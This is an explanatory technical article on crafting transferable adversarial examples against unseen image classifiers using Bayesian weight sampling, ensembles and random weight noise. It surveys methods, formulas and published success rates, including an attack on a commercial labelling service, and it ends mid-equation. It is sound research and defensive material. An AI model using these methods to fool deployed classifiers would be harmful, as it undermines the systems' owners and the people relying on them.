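# Bayesian weight sampling and random weight perturbation for transferable adversarial examples

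## Transfer attacks and the unseen weights of the target

Bayesian weight sampling and random weight perturbation are two ways of making adversarial examples that fool an image classifier the attacker cannot inspect. Both use many settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas older attacks used one trained network. Bayesian methods draw the settings from an approximate probability distribution over weights, and perturbation methods randomly change the weights of a single trained network. Researchers ran most of the core experiments between 2020 and 2023, largely on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten.

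*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier err. Such inputs cause errors far more often than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 4/255 in the maximum norm (L∞) lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. An L2 budget caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest change little.

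An attacker who holds a classifier's weights can calculate which pixel changes raise its error. An attacker without them can send trial images to the classifier and study its outputs, or can try a transfer attack, which needs no prior contact with the classifier. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model or set of models whose weights they hold, and hopes that the target, the unseen model, also misclassifies it. The transfer success rate is the share of these examples that the target misclassifies. Most experiments start from images that the target classifies correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only the examples that fool the surrogate. This restriction hardly changes the rate for an attack that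 fools the surrogate nearly every time, but it can inflate the rate for a weak one.

### The iterative fast gradient sign method

The usual starting point is the iterative fast gradient sign method, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced under the name "basic iterative method". Let x be the original image, y its true label, θ the surrogate's weights and L the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate gives the true label less probability. The attack starts at x₀ = x and repeats

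$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y; \theta)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient ∇L gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keeps all values within the valid range for an image. Each gradient takes one backward pass, a calculation from the loss back through the network to the pixels. Backward passes account for most of an attack's computation and are the unit used to measure it. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, used 50 steps of size ε/10 because transfer success rates had levelled off by then.

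Three relatives of I-FGSM recur in the literature:

- FGSM takes a single step of size ε.
- MI-FGSM adds momentum: it follows the sign of a decaying running sum of past gradients.
- PGD starts from a random point within the budget and may restart from several.

More steps make the attack stronger on the surrogate but often weaker on other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which proposed the momentum variant, explains this by how closely each attack fits the surrogate. FGSM underfits because it treats the loss as linear over the whole budget, which is too crude an approximation. I-FGSM greedily climbs to a nearby local maximum of the surrogate's loss, whose position may depend on details of that one network's weights. With examples crafted on Inception-v3, I-FGSM fooled that network 100% of the time but fooled Inception-v4 only 22.8% of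 the time, while FGSM's rates were 72.3% and 28.2%. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8% and kept its rate on Inception-v3 at 100%.

The pattern still holds on newer targets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, with 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps for most untargeted attacks. The targets below are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the surrogates are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image.

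| Attack and surrogate | ResNet-50 (part of the surrogate) | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one ResNet-50 | 49.2% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM, one ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM, one ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| MI-FGSM, four convolutional networks | 99.4% | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

Three extra surrogates more than doubled the success rate on every one of these transformers, although none of the four surrogates was a transformer.

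### Why several networks help

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea of attacking several networks at once in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They hypothesised that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another one. To test this, they held out each of five ImageNet networks in turn as the target and optimized examples for 100 images against the average prediction of the other four. The held-out network classified at most 6% of these examples correctly. When they used a single network as the surrogate, the target classified between 5% and 39% correctly, even though those examples had larger distortions. A single surrogate matched the ensemble only when VGG-16 was used to attack GoogLeNet.

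They also tested Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they did not know. They used targeted examples, which aim at a chosen wrong class. Clarifai.com returned labels unrelated to the image for 57% of the examples crafted on VGG-16 alone and 76% of those crafted on four networks. The comparison is rough because the team judged the labels by eye, on 100 images per method.

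The gradient of network i can be written as s + uᵢ, where s is common to all the networks and uᵢ is specific to network i. Averaging over N networks leaves s unchanged, while the length of the average uᵢ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the uᵢ are unrelated and about equally long. The shared part need not be large. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal. Yet on a plane through one example image, the networks' decision boundaries, which enclose the region around the image where the label stays correct, lay close together. If the gradients were exactly orthogonal, a small step along one network's gradient would not be expected to transfer to another network. Transfer must therefore come from a small shared component, or from agreement that appears only further from the original image.

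Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the benefit of numbers into a theorem. They regard the N surrogates as draws from a probability distribution over weights. Let L_P(x) be the average loss at image x over that whole distribution and L_E(x) the average over the N surrogates. The attacker wants the image x* within the budget that maximizes L_P, but can only find the image x̂ that maximizes L_E. The shortfall obeys

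$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(\hat{x}) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_x \big|L_P(x) - L_E(x)\big|.$$

The proof replaces L_P with L_E at each of the two images, which changes the loss by at most the largest gap between L_P and L_E, and then uses L_E(x̂) ≥ L_E(x*), which holds by construction. An ensemble whose average loss tracks the average over all models therefore yields examples close to the best available. For fully connected networks, the bound on the complexity term in their analysis falls as 1/√N, which suggests that each further model helps less.

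Transfer depends on how much the surrogates differ as well as how many there are. For a squared-error loss, L_P is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across models. From this, Yao and colleagues conclude that surrogates should be easy to fool with the same image but different from one another, although these aims conflict. Near-copies of one network add little to an ensemble, which matters for any method that creates surrogates by making small changes to a single set of weights. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compared ensembles of four, six and eight surrogates on 17 targets, and every attack it tested became more successful as the number of surrogates rose.

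### Known and unknown architectures

An architecture is the layout of a network: its layers, their sizes and their connections. Two networks with the same architecture can have different weights, because training starts from random values and presents the data in random order. In same-architecture transfer, the attacker knows the target's layout but not its weights. In cross-architecture transfer, the target's layout also differs from that of the network used to craft the attack. The theorem above applies most naturally to the first case, since no distribution over the weights of a ResNet-50 can produce a transformer.

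Transfer rates can drop sharply when the target's architecture differs from the surrogate's. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) ran I-FGSM on one ResNet-50 and tested the resulting examples on eight ImageNet networks. The attack worked best on another ResNet-50, where the attacker lacked only the weights, but even that network misclassified only 45.3% of the examples. The rate fell to 29.6% on the deeper ResNet-152, 16.6% on VGG-19 and 5.3% on Inception-v3. However, in the 2016 experiments, which used much larger distortions, examples crafted on one ResNet did not consistently transfer better to other ResNets than examples crafted on VGG-16 did.

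### Distributions over weights

One way to get several surrogates is to train a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks whose predictions are averaged. Each network is trained independently from different random initial weights, with the data reshuffled. The members tend to differ in useful ways, but each requires a full training run. The ImageNet ensemble in the 2020 experiments contained up to 15 ResNet-50s, each trained for 130 passes over the training set.

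Bayesian statistics offers another source. A prior p(θ) assigns probabilities to weight settings before any data come in; a common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights. The training data D then raise the probability of settings that predict the correct labels and lower that of the others. The result is the posterior over weights,

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

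Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights. The posterior describes all the settings that remain plausible, with their relative probabilities. Bayesian model averaging takes the prediction of every such setting and averages them in proportion to those probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights, so in practice one draws a limited number S of weight samples, each a complete setting of the weights, and averages over those:

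$$p(y \mid x, D) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

The attacker can use this average instead of the single surrogate. Gubri and colleagues (2020) justify this on the grounds that the target's weights are approximately one more draw from the same posterior. A weight ensemble is a set of weight samples of one architecture that come from one trained network or one training run. It usually takes far less compute to produce than a deep ensemble of the same size.

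### Averaging at each step or cycling through the set

An attacker with S weight samples can use all of them at every step. Dong and colleagues compared combining the models' losses, their predicted probabilities, and their logits, which are the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Combining the logits worked best in their tests. All three methods require a backward pass through each of the S models at every step, so an attack of T steps takes S × T backward passes.

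The alternative is to use one model per step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, called this a longitudinal ensemble. Gubri and colleagues applied it to posterior samples in 2020: they shuffled the samples once and then took them in turn, starting again at the first when the set ran out. The update stays as before, except that the weights change with the step:

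$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, y; \theta_{t \bmod S})\big)\Big).$$

For an attack of 50 steps the costs are as follows.

| Weight samples in the set | Backward passes, all samples at every step | Backward passes, one sample per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 500 | 50 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 |

An attack that computes 50 gradients can use each of ten samples five times or each of 50 samples once, and any samples beyond 50 go unused. Memory use during the attack need not grow with the number of samples either, since only one model has to be active at a time. If the surrogate includes several architectures, the 2020 method averages one gradient per architecture at each step, so computation grows with the number of architectures but not with the number of samples. Single-step FGSM cannot benefit because it has no later steps in which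 to use other samples.

Cycling through network variants, one per step, only approximates averaging their gradients. Each gradient comes from a slightly different image, and the attack takes the sign of each gradient before adding them rather than after. Li and colleagues compared the two schemes using ten variants of one ResNet-50, made by randomly rescaling its internal connections. In a ten-step I-FGSM attack, the original network alone reached an average success rate of 16.3% on unseen targets. Cycling reached 23.4% with the same number of backward passes, more than half of the gain from using all ten variants at every step, which reached 28.8% with ten times as many passes. With Inception-v3 as the base network, both schemes reached 6.3%.

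### Batch-normalization statistics

Changing a network's weights has a side effect that can ruin a weight sample. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. For a signal a, such a layer computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta,$$

where γ and β are trained weights, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the signal. During training the layer takes μ and σ² from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of both. Once training ends, it uses the stored averages.

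Those averages describe the signals the old weights produced. If the weights in earlier layers change, the signals shift or spread out, and the stored μ and σ² no longer match them. The layer then passes on badly scaled values, the next layer adds its own mismatch, and weights that would otherwise classify well can perform poorly. To fix this, the attacker runs training images forward through the network with the new weights and records fresh statistics. Gubri and colleagues did this for every sample they drew from a Gaussian distribution over weights, using the full training set for CIFAR-10 and a random tenth of the training set for ImageNet. This requires no backward passes, and the attacker does it once per weight sample, however many images they attack.

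## Treating the target as a draw from a posterior over weights

An attacker may know a target model's exact training procedure but not its weights. Gubri and colleagues represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the weights, which they approximate with the posterior, and look for the image change that works best on average over that distribution. Researchers disagree about how good the approximation is. A deep ensemble can supply the same kind of weights without Bayesian statistics.

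### What the attacker knows

The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The attacker knows the target's architecture, and can therefore compute its predictions for any given weights.
- The attacker knows the training set D.
- The attacker does not know the weights, which the owner found by maximum likelihood, that is, by making the training labels as probable as possible.
- The attacker knows a reasonable prior over the weights.
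- The attacker cannot send images to the target and study its answers.

The second assumption suits public benchmarks such as ImageNet better than commercial services, whose training data are usually secret.

The target's weights remain uncertain because training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, follows the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of training images. The attacker can therefore treat the target's weights as a random variable.

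The prior comes from weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include. With N training images and a penalty of strength λ, training minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by N turns the first term into −log p(D | θ) and the second into Nλ‖θ‖²/2. Up to a constant, the second term is the negative log density of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/(Nλ) for each weight. With 50,000 images and λ = 0.0001, for example, the variance is 0.2. An attacker who knows λ therefore also knows the prior. Training with weight decay searches for the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

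### The attack objective

Let δ be the change to the image. If the target's weights follow the posterior, the best change within the budget is

$$\delta^*\in\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\big[\,p(y\mid x+\delta,\theta)\,\big].$$

The quantity in the expectation is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the true class. Its average over the posterior is called the Bayesian model average, or the posterior predictive probability. In practice, the attacker estimates this average with the mean over S weight samples.

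An ordinary attack on one surrogate solves the same problem more crudely, by putting all of the posterior's mass on the trained weights θ_MAP and minimizing p(y | x + δ, θ_MAP). For one network, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so minimizing the probability is the same as maximizing the loss, which is what I-FGSM does. Gubri and colleagues interpret earlier tricks, such as randomly transforming the image or the network during the attack, as ways to limit overfitting to this one set of weights.

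### Unknown architectures

If the attacker does not know the architecture either, it becomes a second random variable. Each candidate architecture a has a prior probability p(a), and the posterior predictive probability becomes a weighted average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_a p(a\mid D)\,p(y\mid x,D,a),\qquad p(a\mid D)\propto p(D\mid a)\,p(a).$$

The factor p(D | a), called the evidence, is the probability that architecture a assigns to the training labels after averaging over its prior on weights. The attacker can draw weight samples for each candidate architecture and average the results, first drawing a subset of architectures according to p(a) if there are many.

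Gubri and colleagues assume that all candidate architectures have roughly equal evidence, which they call a strong but reasonable assumption for popular architectures that suit the benchmark datasets. Real evidence values are probably far from equal, because evidence is a product over the training labels and small differences compound. An architecture that gave each of 50,000 labels 0.1% more probability than its rival would have about 5 × 10²¹ times the evidence and receive almost all the weight in the average. Equal weights may still work better for the attacker, because the target's owner need not choose the architecture with the most evidence. The attacker's guess about that choice, p(a), is therefore a more useful guide than the evidence.

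The experiments also depart from the theory in which models they include. Bayesian model averaging assumes that the true model is among the candidates. Gubri and colleagues say they prefer it to ordinary ensembling for this reason, since ensembling can do better when the true model is missing. But in their cross-architecture tests, they left the target's architecture out of the surrogate to keep the comparison with earlier ensemble attacks fair. Success in that case doesn't follow from the formula. They suggest that attacks can still transfer because different architectures are partly vulnerable to the same image changes.

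### SGD around a single solution

The approach needs the end points of training to resemble posterior samples. Gubri and colleagues treat this as an empirical fact and say that a definitive proof would strengthen their case. One of their two main sources is Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*. They studied SGD with a constant learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each step. Such a run approaches a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it, since every batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt and colleagues derived the distribution of the weights it visits from four assumptions:

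- The noise in the gradient is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C stays the same throughout the region.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

The weights then follow a Gaussian centred on the minimum. Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size and A the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes the curvature of the bowl. The covariance Σ of the weights satisfies

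$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

The posterior near the same minimum has covariance A⁻¹/N. Substituting this into the left side gives 2/N times the identity matrix. SGD with a single learning rate can therefore reproduce the posterior exactly only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, the learning rate η = 2BK/(N tr C) minimizes the mismatch between the two distributions but doesn't remove it, where K is the number of weights and tr C is the total noise variance. Mandt and colleagues showed that rescaling each step by the inverse of C would remove the mismatch, but the matrix is impractically large for big models.

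Most targets are trained with a learning rate that falls towards the end, and the equation implies that the spread of the weights shrinks in proportion. Gubri and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 targets for 300 passes over the data and divided the rate by ten every 75 passes, so it ended at a thousandth of its initial value. They used Adam, a variant of SGD to which the equation applies only loosely, but the direction of the effect should be the same: the weights settle close to the minimum, and little of the posterior's local spread remains.

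Physicists describe this difference with a temperature T. A tempered posterior is the posterior raised to the power 1/T, so a temperature below 1 concentrates it around the best solutions. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that SGD would sample from such a distribution if its noise were constant and equal in all directions, and from the posterior itself only at T = 1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still uses this description for small steps and small batches. The temperature falls as the learning rate falls, and reaches zero when the noise disappears. Even then the two procedures can differ, because training without noise can stay trapped wherever it first settles, whereas sampling with very slight noise escapes if it runs for an unlimited time (*Phase Transitions in Attention*, 2026).

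The quadratic bowl is also unrealistic for neural networks, whose loss often stays flat in some directions. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) replaces it with a model of diffusion through a porous material, because weights were found to drift more slowly late in training than ordinary diffusion predicts. In this model, SGD's long-run distribution within one region is a tempered posterior that also depends on which weights SGD can easily reach. This supports a weaker form of the premise, since SGD concentrates more on easily reached weights than the posterior does.

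### SGD across many solutions

A network's loss has many minima, and independent training runs usually end in different ones. Gubri and colleagues go from a single minimum to the whole posterior by averaging over the minima, and they treat the result as the distribution of SGD's end points. This requires SGD to end near each minimum with roughly the probability that the posterior assigns to the region around it.

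Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, proved that a simplified form of training does not sample weights from the posterior. They considered gradient descent without batch noise on a loss with separate minima. The probability of ending at a given minimum equals the share of random starting points from which descent leads there. If 70% of starting points lead to one minimum, 70% of targets will end there, even if the posterior puts only 20% of its probability around it. Real networks have connected sets of minima rather than isolated points, but Wild and colleagues argue that where training ends still depends on the starting distribution. They conclude that a deep ensemble does not sample from the posterior.

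They also found that the distinction can be hard to see in practice. On eight small regression datasets, adding the noise that correct posterior sampling requires gave no consistent improvement over a deep ensemble. They attribute this to the ensemble having far fewer members than the loss has minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 runs, 16 runs each ended in a minimum that no other run reached, and the noise only moved them slightly within it.

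In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false" for real networks. They find it more plausible that the probability of training reaching a basin, a region from which training leads to the same low-loss area, is proportional to the prior probability of the basin's low-loss weights. Within a basin, the trained weights would not follow the posterior. If they are right, treating the target as a posterior draw gives better support to surrogates that cover several basins than to those that sample finely around one trained network.

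### Comparisons of predictions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), the second main source, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared networks' predictions rather than their weights. They reduced each task to two classes and defined a function as one complete labelling of a small test set, usually of 100 inputs. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each labelling appeared. For the posterior, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that a Bayesian neural network approaches as its layers grow very wide.

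On handwritten digits, a small fully connected network could in principle produce about 10³⁰ labellings of the test set. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. For the most common labellings, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks and for several variants of SGD, though the details varied with the training settings.

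This is good evidence that SGD and the posterior favour the same predictions, but a transfer attack also depends on the networks' gradients and the distances from the images to their decision boundaries. Two networks can label 100 images identically and differ in either. The networks tested were also small, and their prior was the distribution of initial weights, not the one that weight decay implies, though Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which the exact choice of prior made little difference to the functions.

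Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested larger networks against a much more faithful sample from the posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding through weight space and draws from the exact posterior if it runs long enough. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, so they spread the work over 512 specialized chips. The table compares other methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on CIFAR-10. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods give the same most probable class, and total variation measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are.

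| Method | Agreement with the reference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained with SGD | 85.48% | 0.190 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.52% | 0.115 |
| Langevin sampling (SGD with added noise) | 91.54% | 0.110 |
| Cyclical sampling with momentum | 92.67% | 0.099 |
| One reference chain against the other two | 94.01% | 0.074 |

The low figure for the single network is weak evidence against the premise, because a single posterior sample would also differ from the posterior average. The deep ensemble is a fairer test. If SGD's end points were posterior samples, the average of 50 of them should match the reference almost as well as the reference's own chains match one another. It falls short by 2.5 percentage points, so the resemblance is close but incomplete. Izmailov and colleagues trained without random image augmentation or batch normalization, both of which are common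 in practice. They also compared averaged predictions, not the gradients that an attack follows.

### The case for posterior samples rests on cost

Several papers connect deep ensembles to Bayesian statistics. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats an ensemble as an approximate posterior that puts all its probability on a few MAP estimates. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) makes the connection through empirical Bayes, in which the data help determine the prior. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) describes a small modification that makes ensemble members converge to the posterior.

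A transfer attacker doesn't need a Bayesian ensemble. Let q(θ) be the distribution of weights that the target's training procedure produces. The attacker wants to fool a network drawn from q, so the expectation in the attack objective should be over q, and the posterior is only a substitute for it. If the attacker trains a deep ensemble with the same procedure, each member is an exact draw from q, however far q is from the posterior.

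Gubri and colleagues write that, under their five assumptions, a deep ensemble samples exactly from the distribution of the target's weights and is optimal for same-architecture transfer, given unlimited computing power. They add two conditions, that the attacker uses the same optimizer as the target's owner and that the attack reaches the minimum of its objective. The first condition held for their CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments, where they trained the surrogate networks by the same process as the targets. For ImageNet, they downloaded targets from third parties and took the ensemble from another research group, so the match was looser. The second condition can fail when a network is so confident that its gradients vanish, which happened in some of their L2 attacks on independently trained networks.

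The Bayesian argument therefore depends on whether the compute saved by a faster sampling method outweighs the error from the difference between q and the posterior. One such method is cSGLD, which samples weights around several solutions in one training run. Drawing more samples can reduce the error from having a limited number of them, but it cannot reduce the error from the difference between q and the posterior. T-DEE, the number of independently trained networks needed to match the samples' transfer success rate, is used to measure how often the savings in compute are worth that error.

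### Spreading probability in every direction

In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) start from a similar concern about computation. They reason that if all networks for a task follow a common distribution, training more surrogates should help, but training time grows with their number. Unlike Gubri and colleagues, they assume the target's distribution is unknown and almost impossible to estimate, so the attacker should at first treat all directions around the surrogate's weights as equally important.

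The result is an isotropic Gaussian, N(ŵ, σ²I), where ŵ is the surrogate's trained weights and σ sets the spread. Li and colleagues call this a posterior, but the data determine only its centre. The attacker chooses σ and uses the same value for every weight, however much that weight affects the predictions. As σ approaches zero, the attack becomes an ordinary attack on one network. Li and colleagues later relax the isotropic assumption and estimate part of the covariance from training.

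Li and colleagues justify the wide spread by suggesting that transfer may improve when the distribution gives more probability to the target's weights. This can apply literally only to targets with the surrogate's architecture. Their average CIFAR-10 results cover six networks with other architectures, whose weights are not points in the surrogate's weight space. Adding noise raised transfer to those networks, so it must help in some other way, perhaps by steering the attack away from features that depend on the exact values of ŵ.

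### Mean probability and mean loss

Both groups define the goal as minimizing the mean probability of the true class, but they carry out the attack by raising the mean loss. These objectives are equivalent for one network but not for several, although Li and colleagues write them as equal. Suppose one image change gives two networks true-class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.02. The first change gives the lower mean probability (0.50 against 0.505), but an attacker who maximizes the mean loss would choose the second. Its mean loss is 1.96 against 0.69, because the logarithm makes the loss very large when a probability approaches zero.

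The transfer success rate depends on how many networks make a mistake, so it differs from both objectives. With two classes, a network makes a mistake when it gives the true class a probability below 0.5.

| True-class probabilities | Mean probability | Mean loss | Networks fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 0.99 and 0.02 | 0.505 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 0.51 and 0.01 | 0.26 | 2.64 | 1 |

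The first change fools both networks, but the other changes each have a higher mean loss, and the third also has a lower mean probability.

The gradients show where the objectives part. Write pₛ for the probability that network s gives to the true class and Lₛ = −log pₛ for its loss. Then

$$-\nabla_x\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}p_s=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}p_s\,\nabla_x L_s,\qquad \nabla_x\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}L_s=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\nabla_x L_s .$$

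The mean-probability gradient has an extra factor pₛ, which reduces the influence of networks that the attack has already fooled. The derivative of Lₛ with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − pₛ. If one network assigns the true class a probability of 0.99 and a fooled network assigns it 0.02, the fooled network has 98 times as much influence at the logits under the mean loss, and about twice as much under the mean probability.

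Both objectives produce the same step when an attack uses one network per step and keeps only the sign of the gradient, because multiplying a gradient by the positive number pₛ does not change its sign. This applies to the cycling version of I-FGSM that Gubri and colleagues used when they sampled a single architecture. The choice of objective still matters when an attack averages gradients before taking the sign, as theirs did for single-step FGSM and for surrogates with several architectures.

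## Adding Gaussian noise to the weights at each attack step

An attacker with only one pretrained network can make many surrogates by adding Gaussian noise to its weights. Each noisy copy is a draw from the isotropic Gaussian N(ŵ, σ²I) around the trained weights ŵ and needs no further training. Gubri and colleagues tried this in 2022 as a preliminary experiment for *LGV* and called the resulting surrogate RD, for "random directions". In 2023, Li and colleagues used the same distribution as the simplest form of their Bayesian attack. Both groups then developed stronger methods.

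### The procedure

Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Draw a noise vector e with one entry per weight. The entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Add e to ŵ, which gives one complete weight sample.
3. Run training images forward through the noisy network to refresh its batch-normalization statistics. Gubri and colleagues do this, while Li and colleagues do not mention it.
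4. Compute the gradient of the noisy network's loss with respect to the pixels and take an ordinary I-FGSM step.

Each draw adds new noise to ŵ, so the noise does not accumulate. Gubri and colleagues built 50 noisy copies of a ResNet-50 and used one at each step, so their attack took no more backward passes than an attack on the original network. Li and colleagues averaged the loss over several new draws at each step.

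The noise has to change during the attack to improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues also tested fixed noise by moving the weights away from ŵ in ten random directions, at increasing distances, and running all the I-FGSM steps on each resulting network. None of the ten directions improved transfer, and the target's loss on the adversarial examples fell steadily with distance. A noisy copy is therefore a worse surrogate than the original network on its own, and the gain comes from combining many copies.

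### From weight noise to gradient noise

An appendix to *LGV* works out what weight noise does to the gradient that the attack follows. Let g(w) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current image, for a network with weights w. If the loss is smooth enough, a first-order expansion around the trained weights gives

$$g(\hat w+e)=g(\hat w)+J e+o(\lVert e\rVert),\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

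The matrix J has one row per pixel value and one column per weight. Its entry J_ij measures how much the gradient at pixel value i changes when weight j changes. Since e is Gaussian with covariance σ²I, the vector Je is also Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Je\,e^{\top}J^{\top}\big]=J\,\mathbb{E}\big[e\,e^{\top}\big]J^{\top}=\sigma^2JJ^{\top}.$$

To first order, the attack follows a random gradient drawn from N(g(ŵ), σ²JJᵀ). A pixel value receives a lot of noise if its gradient depends strongly on the weights, and two pixel values receive correlated noise if their gradients depend on the same weights. White noise added directly to the gradient would instead have the same variance at every pixel value and no correlation between them. For a 224 × 224 colour image and a ResNet-50, J would have almost four trillion entries, but the attacker never has to compute it because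 one backward pass through the noisy network already includes the term Je.

A small example shows where the correlations come from. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which unit h has an input filter u_h and an output weight v_h, and passes on its signal only when that signal is positive. The gradient of the network's score with respect to the image is the sum of v_h u_h over the active units. Suppose noise a_h enters each output weight and a noise vector b_h enters each filter, and that the same units stay active. To first order, the gradient changes by

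$$\sum_h a_h u_h+\sum_h v_h b_h,\qquad\text{with covariance}\qquad \sigma^2\Big(\sum_h u_hu_h^{\top}+\sum_h v_h^2\,I\Big).$$

Noise in the filters produces white noise in the pixels, while noise in the output weights strengthens some of the network's learned filters and weakens others. In a deep network, noise in any later layer passes back to the pixels through the trained layers before it and takes on their structure. Another network trained on the same images may well have learned similar filters and combined them in different proportions. If so, changing the filters' proportions imitates the differences between networks better than white noise does.

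### White noise on the gradient

To test whether the structure matters, Gubri and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added white noise to the input gradient at each I-FGSM step. They varied the noise's standard deviation from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² and tested both L∞ and L2 attacks on eight targets. None of these noise levels improved transfer. Earlier work had found that taking a random step before single-step FGSM makes the adversarial examples less transferable.

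White noise carries no information about other networks. In an L∞ attack, it mainly flips signs at pixels with small gradients, and because these flips are independent, they largely cancel over 50 steps. The control rules out the explanation that any randomness helps, for instance by moving the attack out of a poor local maximum. Gubri and colleagues also tested a wide range of noise levels, so it is unlikely that they chose the wrong amount. They conclude that the structure of the noise is key to the improvement.

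The covariance σ²JJᵀ is probably only part of the explanation, however, because noisy weights also help single-step FGSM. Li and colleagues found that they raised its average success rate from 30.51% to 36.22% on CIFAR-10 and, in results reported in an appendix, from 27.12% to 40.16% on ImageNet. The first-order account doesn't explain these gains. The term Je has mean zero, so to first order the average gradient over many noisy networks is the original gradient, and FGSM has no later steps in which different gradients could correct one another.

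The next term of the expansion offers a reason. Averaged over the noise, the loss at image x is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[L(x,y;\hat w+e)\big]\approx L(x,y;\hat w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x),$$

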